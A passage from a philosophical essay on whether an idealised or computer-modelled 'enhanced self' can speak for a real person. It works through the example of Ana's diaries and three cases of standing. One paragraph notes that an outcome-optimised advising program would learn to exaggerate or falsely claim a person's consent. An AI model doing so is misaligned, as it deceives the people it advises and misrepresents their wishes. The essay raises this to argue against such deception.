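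Their concern is realistic, because false beliefs can be useful. A patient with inflated confidence in a treatment may be more likely to keep taking it, so a program optimized only for outcomes would learn to exaggerate. Kazeev and Phan would allow it to choose its emphasis and timing, as an honest doctor does, but not to make things up. Even if the extrapolated Ana would approve of telling her younger self that the diaries had burned in a fire, the computer shouldn't do it.

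These limits also rule out one kind of false claim about standing. If Ana has refused permission, a program that reports "Ana has agreed" makes a false claim, even if every extrapolated Ana would agree. It can truthfully report only that its model of an improved Ana would agree. But the limits don't determine who should decide. A program could describe its model accurately and break no law, yet still not be entitled to advise the publisher.

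Kazeev and Phan expect the objection that their limits come from one cultural tradition. They accept that any defence of the limits is rooted in a tradition, but reply that accuracy and honesty can be judged against something outside people's preferences. That reply is stronger for accuracy than for the choice to put honesty above a patient's health, which facts alone can't justify. Ana may have a more personal reason to want the limit, because she can't judge the extrapolated Ana's advice if the computer may lie to her about what would follow from it.

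### Three ways to meet an enhanced self

The wise old woman's situation varies a good deal from case to case, and so does her claim to speak for the original. Premise 5 seems plausible as long as we picture the same woman in every case.

Suppose first that Ana has really had the treatments. The woman of 130 owns the diaries, her name will be on the cover, and her brother will be angry with her. People can sue her, argue with her and remind her of what she used to say. All this supports her standing to decide for herself. She may also report what she remembers of the younger Ana's reasons, and her testimony deserves respect. If the younger Ana left no instructions, perhaps nobody is better placed than the older Ana to speak for her. If the younger Ana did leave instructions, the older Ana can override them as the present owner, but she should do so in her own name.

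Suppose instead that technicians scan Ana's brain at thirty, build a copy of her, and give the copy the hundred treatments while Ana carries on living. The copy remembers writing the diaries and may share all of Ana's values, but Ana objects to publishing the diaries. Here Yudkowsky's rule for friends and Pitkin's condition give the same answer, because the person being represented is present and refuses. The copy may have claims of her own, such as a claim to write about the childhood she remembers as hers. But if she sells Ana's house, Ana loses her home. The copy's greater intelligence gives Ana a reason to listen to her, as ideal advisers might deserve a hearing, and Ana can appoint her to handle particular matters, as she might appoint a gifted accountant.

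In the remaining case, the enhanced Ana exists only as a computer's description, so Ana at thirty will bear all the consequences of the computer's advice. If it wrongly recommends that she sell the house, the enhanced Ana loses nothing. Somebody also has to choose the program and decide which of Ana's many possible improvements it should follow. If it gives bad advice, Ana can complain only to the people who run it.

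| Case | Who lives with the result | What could give the enhanced self standing |
|---|---|---|
| Ana has become the enhanced self | Mostly the enhanced Ana, and those close to her | For her own decisions, her life and ownership; for her younger self's, what that self authorized |
| Ana still exists and objects | Mostly the original Ana | Only Ana's permission, which she can withdraw |
| A computer describes the enhanced self | The original Ana | Only Ana's permission, with the operators answerable for errors |

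So premise 5 fails for standing even if the computed Ana and the real Ana of 130 would use the same words. The real Ana may decide about the diaries because they are hers and she will live with the consequences, but neither reason applies to the computed description of her.

The computed self is most useful when the original can't speak. If Ana is unconscious at thirty and left no instructions, her brother may have to decide whether surgeons should operate. He could use a program to estimate what she would choose if she understood the risks as well as the surgeons do. This is a modest extrapolation, close to Fred and the diamond, and it might correct his own guess, since relatives often guess wrong. He has less reason to rely on an estimate of what she would choose after a hundred treatments, because Ana will still be thirty when she wakes up from the operation, and he should be able to explain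 to her why he agreed to it.
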